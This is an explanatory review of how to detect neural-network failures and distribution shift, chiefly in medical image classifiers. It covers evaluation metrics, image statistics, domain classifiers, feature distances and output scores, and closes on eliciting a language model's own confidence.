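# Combining Detector Scores and Model Self-Reports to Detect Failures in Neural Networks

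## What failure detection is and how it is measured

Failure detection is the attempt to identify a neural network's wrong outputs before anyone knows the correct ones. A failure may be one wrong output or a drop in accuracy over a whole batch of inputs. The output alone often doesn't reveal a failure, because a network answers in the same format whether it handles an input well or badly. Operators therefore compute other numbers, called signals. They can measure how unusual the input looks, examine the activations inside the network, or ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. A detector computes a signal and raises an alarm when the signal crosses a threshold. A combiner merges several signals into one score or decision.

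A hospital that replaces its X-ray machine can face both. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart and related conditions on chest X-rays from a Brazilian hospital, each on images from one manufacturer's machines. One network scored a diseased image higher than a healthy one in 91.7% of pairs when the images came from the manufacturer it had trained on, and in 80.1% when they came from another. When the two manufacturers swapped roles, the figure fell only from 89.8% to 88.0%, so the size of the drop is hard to predict. In a smaller experiment, *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 300 Fujifilm images to tell COVID-19 from healthy lungs. It did no better than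 chance on General Electric images from a second hospital.

Those two studies measured accuracy, while others have examined confidence. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes many of the errors that follow a change of hospital as silent, meaning that the wrong output looks no less confident than a correct one. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) compared nine confidence scores on four biomedical tasks and found none that reliably prevents such errors. When Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues grouped their test images by the network's internal activations, however, the groups matched the X-ray machines and did not separate sick patients from healthy ones. A signal taken from inside the network could therefore have warned of the change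 of machine in that study.

### Three tasks that share a name

Researchers use "failure detection" and similar terms for at least three tasks, and a method that works well for one can be nearly useless for another.

Misclassification detection means spotting a wrong answer on a familiar kind of input. For example, a classifier might miss a faint lesion in an X-ray, even though the image comes from the usual machine and shows a disease it was trained to recognize. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) tested nine confidence scores on this task alone, using six medical datasets, and judged the problem far from solved.

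Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means spotting an input unlike those the model was built to handle. For example, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found that a public chest X-ray collection included an X-ray of a skull, annotated with lung diseases. None of a chest X-ray classifier's labels is right for such an input, and low confidence does not reliably identify it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane happens to have features that distinguish cats from dogs. The classifier's uncertainty is about which label to assign, not whether the input belongs with the training data.

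Shift detection tests whether a batch comes from the same distribution as some reference data. A batch can shift even when every image in it is ordinary. If pneumonia becomes twice as common in winter, for example, each X-ray still resembles many in the training set, and only the proportions have changed. Conversely, one odd image, such as the skull, will hardly change the statistics of a batch of thousands.

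The confusion affects published results through the label that researchers use to score a detector. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, observe that most work on OOD detection is presented as a way to catch classifier errors but tests whether the detector separates "outliers" from "inliers". They imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears and is shown a breed of ape missing from its training data. The answer "ape" would be correct, but scoring against the outlier label may still reward a detector for rejecting the image. It also rewards the detector for accepting a familiar bear that the classifier has misclassified. Li and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that the usual methods measure uncertainty or unusual activations when the task is to recognise foreign data. Both complaints can be true because they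 concern different goals, so a benchmark figure is hard to interpret without knowing which goal was scored.

### How the data can change

In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) distinguish three kinds of distribution shift by which part of the joint distribution of the input X and the right answer Y changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while P(Y | X), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. The new scanner is roughly an example, since it changes the pixels but not the lungs. Writers on medical imaging often call this case acquisition shift. A covariate shift can leave the classifier's performance intact, and *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) gives mild image corruption as an example.

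In prevalence shift, also known as label shift, the class frequencies P(Y) change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X | Y), does not. Guan and colleagues describe a model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and then used at one where 20% do. If the model correctly puts a patient's risk at 50% in the first hospital, the patient's findings must have multiplied the odds of sepsis by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. In the second hospital, the same findings raise the odds from 1:4 to 9:4, so the true risk is 69%. The model still ranks patients in the right order there, but its risk estimates are too low.

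In concept shift, the right answer for a given input changes. For instance, under a new clinical guideline, the same test results may lead to a different diagnosis.

Unlabelled inputs alone cannot reveal a pure concept shift. If P(X) is the same before and after the guideline changes, and nobody has altered the model, then image statistics, internal activations and the model's confidence all keep the same distribution, because a fixed procedure computes them from X. A test on any of these signals, or on all of them together, will raise alarms no more often than it did before the change. Detecting the shift requires correct answers for some recent cases. Real concept shifts often come with a change in the inputs, which may trigger a detector even though it cannot detect the change in the correct answers.

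The right remedy also depends on the kind of shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that a light adjustment of the outputs often corrects a prevalence shift but can make matters much worse when the scanner caused the shift.

### Counting alarms and misses

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 100 wrong, and a detector gives each reading a score. The operator picks a threshold, and every reading that scores above it raises an alarm.

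| | Classifier wrong | Classifier right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| No alarm | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false alarm rate is the share of correct readings that raise an alarm, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Missed failures are wrong readings that raise no alarm, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Lowering the threshold would catch more of those 40, but it would also send a doctor more of the 810 correct readings that currently raise no alarm. How far the doctor should trust an alarm also depends on how common failures are. In this table, 60 of 150 alarms are genuine. If the classifier made only 10 errors in 1,000 readings and the detector kept the same two rates, about 6 of 105 alarms would be genuine.

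AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector without fixing a threshold. If every failure is paired with every correct reading, giving 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the failure has the more alarming score. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC can also measure a classifier, with diseased and healthy images in place of failures and correct readings, as in the percentages from the Brazilian X-rays above. A classifier with a high AUROC can have a detector with a low one. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, two classifiers reached average AUROCs of 0.847 and 0.837 for disease at the hospital that supplied their training data. When the classifiers reported a finding, the distance of the score from the decision threshold separated right reports from wrong ones with AUROCs of only 0.646 and 0.660.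 That distance was still the best single signal in most of the study's comparisons.

A good AUROC does not guarantee a good threshold, because AUROC measures only how well the scores rank cases. Chapagai and colleagues tested one classifier on X-rays from Stanford, keeping the decision thresholds from the hospital where it was trained. The share of true cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) that it reported fell from 0.424 to 0.008, or one patient in 121, while its AUROC for edema stayed above 0.82. A failure detector's alarm threshold can fail in the same way when it is used on new data.

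AUROC also depends on which mistakes the classifier makes. Some confidence methods change how the classifier is trained. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method that makes the classifier worse may raise its AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect. They prefer risk-coverage measures, which count the errors that remain after the least confident answers are removed.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: among the answers to which a model gives 80%, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), whose definition Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, set out along with its weaknesses. Sort N predictions into M bins by confidence. For bin m, with n_m predictions, compare the average confidence conf_m with the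 share of correct answers acc_m, and take the weighted average of the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|, summed over the M bins.

If one bin holds 600 predictions with 95% average confidence and 90% accuracy, and another holds 400 with 70% average confidence and 60% accuracy, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. ECE depends on the bin boundaries and is unstable on small test sets. The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0.

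Calibration and AUROC measure different things. A classifier that assigns 90% confidence to every image and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC for failures is 0.5. Conversely, halving every confidence value would ruin the calibration without changing the ranking, so the AUROC would stay the same. Pedersen and colleagues found something close to the second case in simple classifiers they trained on the activations of a medical image model. AUROCs for disease ranged from 0.839 to 0.905 on three tasks, but the probabilities were miscalibrated to some degree on all three and overconfident on two. The third task had the worst calibration, but it had very few positive cases, so its calibration curve deserves little weight.

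A model that is well calibrated on data like its training data may be poorly calibrated on shifted data. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image tasks with realistic shifts and found that the methods that improved calibration on shifted data often worsened it on unshifted data.

### P-values

Signals can't be compared directly when they come in different units, as when one detector returns a distance in the thousands and another a probability. Converting them to p-values puts them on a common scale. A p-value is the probability, if nothing has changed, of a signal at least as extreme as the one observed. Dadalto and colleagues compute it for a single input by ranking its score against those of reference inputs. If only 8 of 1,000 reference images score as badly as the new one, its p-value is about 0.008. An operator who raises an alarm whenever p is below 0.05 will get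 false alarms on about 5% of normal inputs.

A p-value describes how rare a signal would be among normal data, so a p-value of 0.008 does not mean that failure is 99.2% likely. The probability of failure also depends on how often failures occur and how they affect the signal. For a batch, the p-value also depends on the number of images. A trivial difference yields a tiny p-value if the batch is large enough, while a serious one can go undetected in a small batch. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* confirms on X-rays that detection depends heavily on sample size.

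Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) applied the 5% convention in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, where they monitored two commercial chest X-ray products at two British hospital trusts without correct answers to compare against. For each type of finding, they simulated 5,000 runs of a stable product and set the alarm limit so that about 5% of those runs would cross it. Monitoring more charts raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent charts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will produce at least one in about 40% of stable periods.

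### Why combine signals, and what can go wrong

The reason to use several detectors is that they fail on different inputs. Bungert and colleagues show an image that a classifier got wrong, taken at a clinical centre new to the classifier. The ordinary confidence score was low and would have caught the error, while the score from another method, DeepGamblers, was high and would have missed it. Detectors that test batches of inputs also differ in what they miss. In the 2024 experiments of Roschewitz and colleagues, tests on the classifier's outputs were better at detecting prevalence shift, while tests on internal features were mostly better at detecting changes in scanners and patient groups. With 250 mammography exams, the output test detected 25% of scanner shifts, and feature tests detected at least 80% unless the features came from an untrained network. A hospital cannot know in advance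 which change will occur, so it has reason to run both kinds of test. It also has reason to combine them under one threshold, because separate alarms produce more false alarms.

Merging signals into one score can also hide an abnormal value in one of them. For example, two signals might each be scaled from 0 to 1 and averaged, with an alarm raised above 0.7. If a new scanner pushes the feature signal to 0.95 while the confidence signal stays at 0.2, the average is 0.575 and there is no alarm, although the feature detector alone would have raised one. Using the higher of the two signals would avoid this miss but cause more false alarms.

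Chapagai and colleagues found that pooling hid a real change in the same way when they compared hospitals, although they pooled diseases rather than detectors. Their signal measured how strongly the image regions behind a decision were concentrated on the chest. With all diseases pooled, one classifier's signal barely changed between the training hospital and Stanford (−0.010, p = 0.58). When each disease was analysed separately, the signal fell significantly for five of the six, including by 0.230 for an enlarged heart, and rose significantly for none. The pooled signal didn't show these falls because the two hospitals had a different mix of diseases, which cancelled them out.

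## What image statistics, domain classifiers and internal features reveal

A combiner can only use a change that at least one of its signals registers, so it helps to know first what each signal measures on its own. All of the signals below can be computed without knowing the correct answers, but they require different levels of access to the system. Some are computed from the image file, and others from the network's activations or output.

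### Image statistics and file metadata

The simplest signals are computed directly from the pixels, without a neural network. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) defines brightness as an image's mean luminance and contrast as its standard deviation. It measures sharpness as the log variance of the Laplacian, a filter that responds to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so a blurred image scores low.

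For one image, an operator can check whether a value such as brightness lies outside the range of the reference images. For a batch, operators often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. At each value, the test compares the share of reference images below it with the share of new images below it. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 50% of reference images and 80% of new ones have a brightness below 110, the statistic is at least 0.3.

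These statistics detect changes in exposure, noise and blur, but they carry almost no information about content. For example, randomly shuffling the pixels of an X-ray leaves its brightness and contrast the same. The statistics can also flag changes that cannot affect the classifier's output. If a new machine adds 10 units to every pixel, brightness shifts, but a classifier whose preprocessing subtracts each image's mean receives the same input as before.

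Compression barely changes brightness, so detecting it requires a separate signal. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rounds away fine detail inside each. Heavy compression leaves small steps in pixel values at the block borders, which a program can measure by comparing pixel differences across borders with differences inside blocks. File size per pixel is a cruder signal, since an image with a plain background also makes a small file. If someone saves a compressed image again in a lossless format, the steps remain, although the file type no longer shows that the image was compressed.

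Medical images usually come as DICOM files, whose header records how the machine made the image. *QICOM* (2026), which describes software for evaluating image quality, notes that the header often shows why two images differ, such as in slice thickness, tube current or reconstruction kernel (the filter that makes a CT image smooth or sharp). Monitoring these fields takes little computation. *The Protocol Genome A Self Supervised Learning Framework from DICOM Headers* (2025) proposes an alert whenever a vendor or scanner model drifts by more than 5% in absolute terms.

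Headers can be wrong, however. *QICOM* mentions incorrect series descriptions, missing kernel names and pixel spacing lost in conversion. Comparing the header with the image can reveal such errors. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) describes a model that turns an MRI scan and its header into vectors and places matching pairs close together. As the researchers corrupted more headers, the average similarity between scans and their headers fell steadily. The model detected large edits almost perfectly.

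A scan's header can be correct and still omit important differences in how the image was reconstructed. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, examined CT scans of a test object reconstructed with two different methods. The header's kernel field was "STANDARD" for both. Four pixel statistics (noise level, edge sharpness, the ratio of high to low frequencies, and the correlation between neighbouring pixels) distinguished the reconstructions with AUROCs from 0.91 to 0.99, depending on how much the methods differed.

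Soliman also measured how such changes affect a network that finds lung nodules. Switching from a soft to a sharp kernel on the same raw scan changed the measured diameter by 0.27 mm on average. That moved 8 of 155 nodules across a size threshold for follow-up, with no significant change in the network's confidence. Simulated noise instead lowered confidence, mainly for nodules under 6 mm, while the measured size stayed stable. A monitor based only on confidence would have missed the kernel change, and a single "image quality" score would not have distinguished the two problems. The study covers only one network, and the real kernel change moved the frequency statistic about eight times as far as the simulated one, so an alarm threshold tuned on simulated shifts may be badly wrong for real scanners.

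### Domain classifiers

Hand-picked statistics miss any change that nobody thought to measure. A domain classifier avoids this by learning the difference from the data. The operator labels every reference image 0 and every new image 1, ignoring the diagnoses, and trains a classifier on half of the pooled images. Its accuracy on the other half indicates whether the new images differ from the reference images. Accuracy must be measured on held-out images because a flexible network can memorise its training images and separate them perfectly even when nothing has changed.

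*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016), a standard reference for the method, treats it as a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. If they do, and the two groups are equally large, each held-out prediction is a coin toss, and the number of correct ones follows a binomial distribution:

correct ~ Binomial(N, 0.5), where N is the number of held-out images.

With 20 held-out images, the classifier must get 15 right (75%) for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. With 200 it needs 115 (57.5%), and with 10,000 about 51% is enough. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two weaknesses of such tests. Images used for training can't be used to compute the test statistic, which makes the method unsuitable for small datasets, and counting right and wrong answers reduces statistical power because the count can take only whole-number values.

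A domain classifier has to be trained on a batch of new images, because a single image is not enough. Once trained, it can score individual images, and those it assigns most confidently to the new batch show an operator what has changed. Operators have to train a new classifier for each period, because an old one may miss later changes. Suppose a classifier has learned to separate January's X-rays from last year's by a text marker in the corner. If a new scanner arrives in June and the marker has gone, that classifier has no basis for separating June's images from the reference set. Each new test also adds another chance of a false alarm.

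The method's main drawback is that it responds to any reproducible difference, whether or not the monitored model uses it. A hospital's new logo in the margin would give near-perfect accuracy.

### Internal features

A detector can use the monitored network's own activations, which leave out many irrelevant pixel differences. A typical detector of this kind takes the vector f(x) of activations just before the output layer, often several hundred numbers, and measures its distance from the vectors of the training images.

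*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the Mahalanobis distance. It models each class c as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean μ_c, gives all classes the same covariance matrix Σ, and takes the distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The inverse covariance scales each deviation by how much the activations normally vary. Take two uncorrelated activations with variances of 1 and 100. A deviation of 5 adds 25 to the distance in the first activation and only 0.25 in the second. The inverse covariance also accounts for correlations. If two activations normally rise and fall together, an image with one high and the other low gets a large distance, even when each value is ordinary on its own. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls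 it surprising that classifying by this distance works at least as well as the usual softmax output, and takes the result as support for the Gaussian assumption.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops that assumption. It scales each feature vector to length 1, z = f(x)/‖f(x)‖, and computes the distance to the k-th closest of the stored training vectors:

r_k(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖.

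The method flags an input when its r_k is large. It can work even when a class forms two separate clusters, such as frontal and side-view X-rays, where a single Gaussian would put its mean in the empty space between them. Choosing k above 1 keeps one stray reference image from making a strange input look normal. The operator has to store the reference vectors, but fast search software takes only milliseconds to search even billions of them.

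Neither distance can separate a normal image from an abnormal one if the network maps both to the same activations, so the choice of layer matters. Early layers retain edges, texture and noise, while late layers retain the shapes and categories useful for the network's task and lose much of the fine detail.

Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) compared layers in a medical vision-language model (VLM) in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*. Such a model has one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that an image and its description get similar vectors. It classifies an image by finding the closest of several text prompts, such as "a healthy brain MRI". For each layer, the researchers measured how confidently the model matched the image to the closest prompt. Early layers were best at recognising unfamiliar microscope images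 of tissue, and middle layers were best for brain scans.

On everyday photographs, the pattern was nearly the reverse. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, examined seven kinds of image encoder and found that the final layer was usually the best single layer and that early layers did poorly alone. Averaging in a few selected earlier layers still helped, most consistently in versions of CLIP, a widely used VLM. The results probably differ because unfamiliar photographs mostly show different subjects, whereas unfamiliar tissue images often differ in texture. Both studies also passed early features through a projection built for the final layer, so early layers may score poorly because the projection doesn't suit them, not because they lack useful information. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) argues that no fixed set of layers suits every image,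 so it selects layers separately for each input.

### Output scores

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, the logit f_c(x), and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

The maximum softmax probability, the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class, is the usual confidence score. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed it as a baseline for detecting both wrong answers and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The paper also reports that the probability is misleading in isolation, because wrong answers often receive high values too. Right answers tend to receive even higher values, so a detector can use the ranking.

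Softmax discards the overall size of the logits. A two-class model with logits of 10 and 8 gives its first class a probability of 0.88, and so does one with logits of 2 and 0. The energy score, which *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) introduced, keeps the size. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) writes it as

E(x) = −T log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)/T),

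where T is a temperature, often 1. The energies in the example are −10.1 and −2.1. Higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input, so the weaker logits look more suspicious even though the two probabilities are identical. In plant disease classification, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) found that energy improved on the maximum softmax probability without any retraining. Energy can still miss an unfamiliar object that happens to have strong features of a known class, like the airplane that a cat-and-dog classifier labels with confidence.

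Some products give the operator nothing but a predicted class. Even then, the frequencies of those predictions over a batch form a signal. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, built a method on this for prevalence shift, now known as black-box shift detection. Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia in 80% of the patients who have it and in 10% of those who do not. At a prevalence of 10%, it reports pneumonia in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 17% of all patients. If that share rises to 24%, the new prevalence π must satisfy

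0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.24, so π = 0.2.

With more classes, the same calculation uses the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each prediction for each true class. The matrix must be invertible, meaning that different mixes of diseases always lead to different mixes of predictions. A classifier that reported pneumonia equally often in sick and healthy patients would fail this condition. The method still works if the classifier is otherwise inaccurate or badly calibrated.

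The estimate of 20% also assumes that images of each disease look the same as before. A new scanner that raised false reports from 10% to about 18%, with no change in prevalence, would produce the same 24%. The test would correctly signal a change in either case, but the prevalence estimate would be wrong if the scanner were the cause. Two changes can also cancel out and leave the mix of predictions unchanged.

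### The 2018 comparison of shift detectors

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several of these signals on the same data. They used two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). They created shifts by adding noise to images, by rotating, moving or enlarging them, by applying adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier, or by removing images of one class. They varied the strength of the change, the share of images affected (10%, 50% or 100%) and the batch size (from 10 to 10,000).

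The researchers then tested for shift using the raw pixels, several compressed versions of the pixels, the outputs of an ordinary classifier and the accuracy of a domain classifier. For representations with many dimensions, they ran either a KS test on each dimension, with a strict correction for multiple tests, or one joint test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of images within each batch with the similarity between batches. To their surprise, the separate tests did about as well as the joint one. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each signal detected at the 5% significance level, using separate KS tests for pixels and class probabilities.

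| Signal | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Class probabilities | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Predicted class only | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Domain classifier | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Class probabilities detected shift best, even though the theory behind black-box shift detection covers only prevalence shift and most of these shifts altered the images. Using only the predicted class lost much of that advantage. The domain classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer but caught up with more, as expected from the binomial arithmetic.

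The averages hide large differences between shifts. With 100 images, the test on class probabilities detected strong noise in 63% of trials and the removal of images from one class in 7%. Even with 10,000 images, it detected the weakest noise in only 10% of trials. The figures in the table therefore depend on which shifts the researchers chose, and a hospital should not expect the same rates. The ranking also did not hold in the mammography experiments of Roschewitz and colleagues, where tests on internal features detected scanner changes far more often than tests on the output.

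*Failing Loudly* also contains two cases of harmless change. In one, the reference photographs showed objects from angles of 0° to 175° and the new ones showed them from 180° to 355°. The tests detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. In the other, the tests flagged the official division of MNIST into training and test images, which people had assumed was random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a KS test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. To identify harmful changes, Rabanser and colleagues suggested having someone label the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new batch, then checking the monitored model on those images. This still required labels, but only for a hundredth to a thousandth of the images.

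### Evidence from larger models and real shifts

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses real changes instead of simulated ones. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on others. In one pairing, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Six scores for single images, including the maximum softmax probability and the Mahalanobis distance, separated the two collections with AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77. The Mahalanobis distance performed best but was the slowest, taking 3.7 milliseconds per image while the others took less than one. Tests on batches of 16 to 64 images generally did better, and one was reliable even at 16. However, the published detection rate counts only shifted batches, so it doesn't show how often the tests raise false alarms.

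A shift is easier to detect in a batch than in a single image because averaging reduces random variation. If a shift moves every image's score by half a standard deviation, the AUROC for one image is about 0.64. The mean score of 64 images moves by the same amount, but its random variation is one-eighth as large, so the shift equals four standard errors.

A model can keep performing well even when these methods detect a large shift. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) studied a vision-language model that recognises tumours in tissue images. The reference data came from three hospitals with the same type of scanner, and the new data came from two hospitals with other scanners. A domain classifier separated both new hospitals from the reference almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance was about 130 times its normal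 level at the first new hospital and 270 times at the second. The model's AUROC for tumours fell by about 0.25 at the first but rose slightly at the second, despite the larger distance.

The model's average confidence did track the damage, falling at the first hospital and rising at the second. Guan and Zhou conclude that output scores are more directly informative about accuracy than input scores. But their 40 batches come from just two hospitals, so the evidence amounts to little more than two observations. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, shows that output scores can also react to harmless changes. On four datasets, any loss of accuracy stayed below the paper's threshold for harm, about 4.8 percentage points. Energy and maximum softmax probability still separated new data from old with AUROCs of at least 0.9, as did the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour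 distances.

### Layer profiles in vision-language models

A VLM allows a richer signal than one confidence score, because every layer's image features can be compared with every text prompt. Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026), in *CLASP*, keep the whole grid of similarities, which they call a layer-prompt profile:

Z_ℓk(x) = similarity between the image vector at layer ℓ and the text vector of prompt k.

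Two images can have the same best match at every layer and still differ in the rest of the grid. The method selects a few layers using only familiar images, favouring layers that add information beyond those it has already ranked. It joins the profile from the selected layers to a 32-number summary of the image features and fits one Gaussian to the familiar images. It then scores a new image by its squared Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian.

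On tissue images from unfamiliar tumours, species and scanners, CLASP reached an average AUROC of 0.875 with one medical VLM. The distance on image features alone reached 0.805, and the confidence of the best prompt match in the final layer reached 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Replacing each layer's row of similarities with its maximum lowered CLASP's AUROC to about 0.80, as did ignoring correlations between features. But with a second VLM, image features alone did slightly better than CLASP (0.730 against 0.706).

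With the first VLM, CLASP recognised children's chest X-rays as unfamiliar almost perfectly after calibration on another collection, but its AUROC was only about 0.66 when the unfamiliar X-rays instead showed diseases outside the calibration set. These images share the anatomy and general appearance of the familiar ones, and the difference may occupy a small part of the lung. CLASP also separated healthy brain scans from scans with tumours almost perfectly, but the two groups came from different collections, so the score may reflect the origin of the scans as much as the tumours.

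CLASP's choice of layers was unstable. When Islam and colleagues recalibrated it on about 80% of the familiar images, it selected the original layers in only half of the tissue runs and 30% of the chest X-ray runs. Detection barely changed, which suggests that several sets of layers carry similar information. Operators can therefore infer little from which layers CLASP picks.

Internal features can also help find wrong answers on familiar kinds of input. Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, fitted a Gaussian to CLIP's image features for each class and measured how well a new image fitted CLIP's predicted class relative to the others. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this feature score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.877, while the maximum softmax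 probability reached 0.807 or 0.842, depending on the version of CLIP. The method needs labelled reference images. Its main version, which averages the feature score with softmax confidence, beat the alternatives with as few as ten of these images per class.

That advantage disappeared on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers find especially hard. The averaged score reached at most 0.703, compared with 0.761 for softmax confidence alone. The class Gaussians described ordinary ImageNet photographs and were a poor guide to such different images. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by updating the Gaussians as new images arrive and feeding the resulting densities into a model trained to predict errors.

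### The signals side by side

| Signal | Access needed | Unit | Typical catch | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast, sharpness | Pixels | Input or batch | Changes in exposure, noise or blur | Unfamiliar content with ordinary pixel statistics |
| Compression traces | Pixels or original file | Input or batch | Heavy compression | Light compression, changes in content |
| File metadata | File header | Input or batch | New scanner models or settings | Changes that the header omits or records wrongly |
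| Domain classifier | Reference and new inputs | Batch | Any consistent difference, harmless ones included | Most shifts in small batches, a few odd images in a large one |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations, class means, covariance | Input or batch | New scanners, foreign images | New diseases in otherwise ordinary images |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Activations, stored reference vectors | Input | Inputs far from every reference image | Abnormal inputs with ordinary activations |
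| Layer-prompt profile (CLASP) | Several layers of a VLM, text prompts | Input | New tissue types, scanners or age groups | Unfamiliar findings on chest X-rays |
| Maximum softmax probability | Class probabilities | Input | Inputs near the border between classes | Confident errors |
| Energy | Logits | Input | Inputs with weak evidence for every class | Unfamiliar objects with strong features of a known class |
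| Black-box shift detection | Predicted classes or probabilities | Batch | Changes in class frequencies | Changes that leave the mix of predictions the same |

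## What a model's report of its own confidence adds

An operator computes every signal in the table above from the image, the activations or the output scores. With a language model or a vision-language model (VLM), the operator can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, even if it is a commercial product that returns only text. But the reply comes from the same network as the answer, so whatever causes a wrong answer may also cause high confidence in it. For example, a model that learned the wrong date for a treaty may give that date and then rate it as almost certain.

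### Ways to obtain a self-assessment

The simplest way to get a model to report its confidence is to ask for a number or a phrase. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model its earlier answer and offers ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0).

To measure P(True), the operator shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability that the model gives to "true" as its next token (a word or part of a word). This differs from the probability of the answer itself, which depends on wording. If a model splits its probability between "Paris" and "the city of Paris", each gets a low value although both are right. P(True) requires token probabilities, which most commercial frontier models do not provide, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Comes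 from Experience*.

Agreement among repeated answers, often called self-consistency, needs only text. The operator asks the same question several times with some randomness in the output. If seven of ten answers are "Paris", two are "Lyon" and one is "Marseille", the agreement is 0.7. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same and computes

H = −Σ p_g log p_g, where p_g is the share of answers in group g.

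Here H is 0.80, and it would be 0 if all ten answers agreed. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Long outputs such as computer programs rarely match exactly, so for code Zhang and colleagues measured how much text the ten programs had in common.

A probe does not ask the model anything. It is a small classifier that someone trains on internal features to predict whether an answer is correct, usually a logistic regression:

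P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Here h is the vector of activations at one layer and token, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A probe therefore requires access to the activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Stated confidence requires neither, so the probe has an advantage in any comparison between them.

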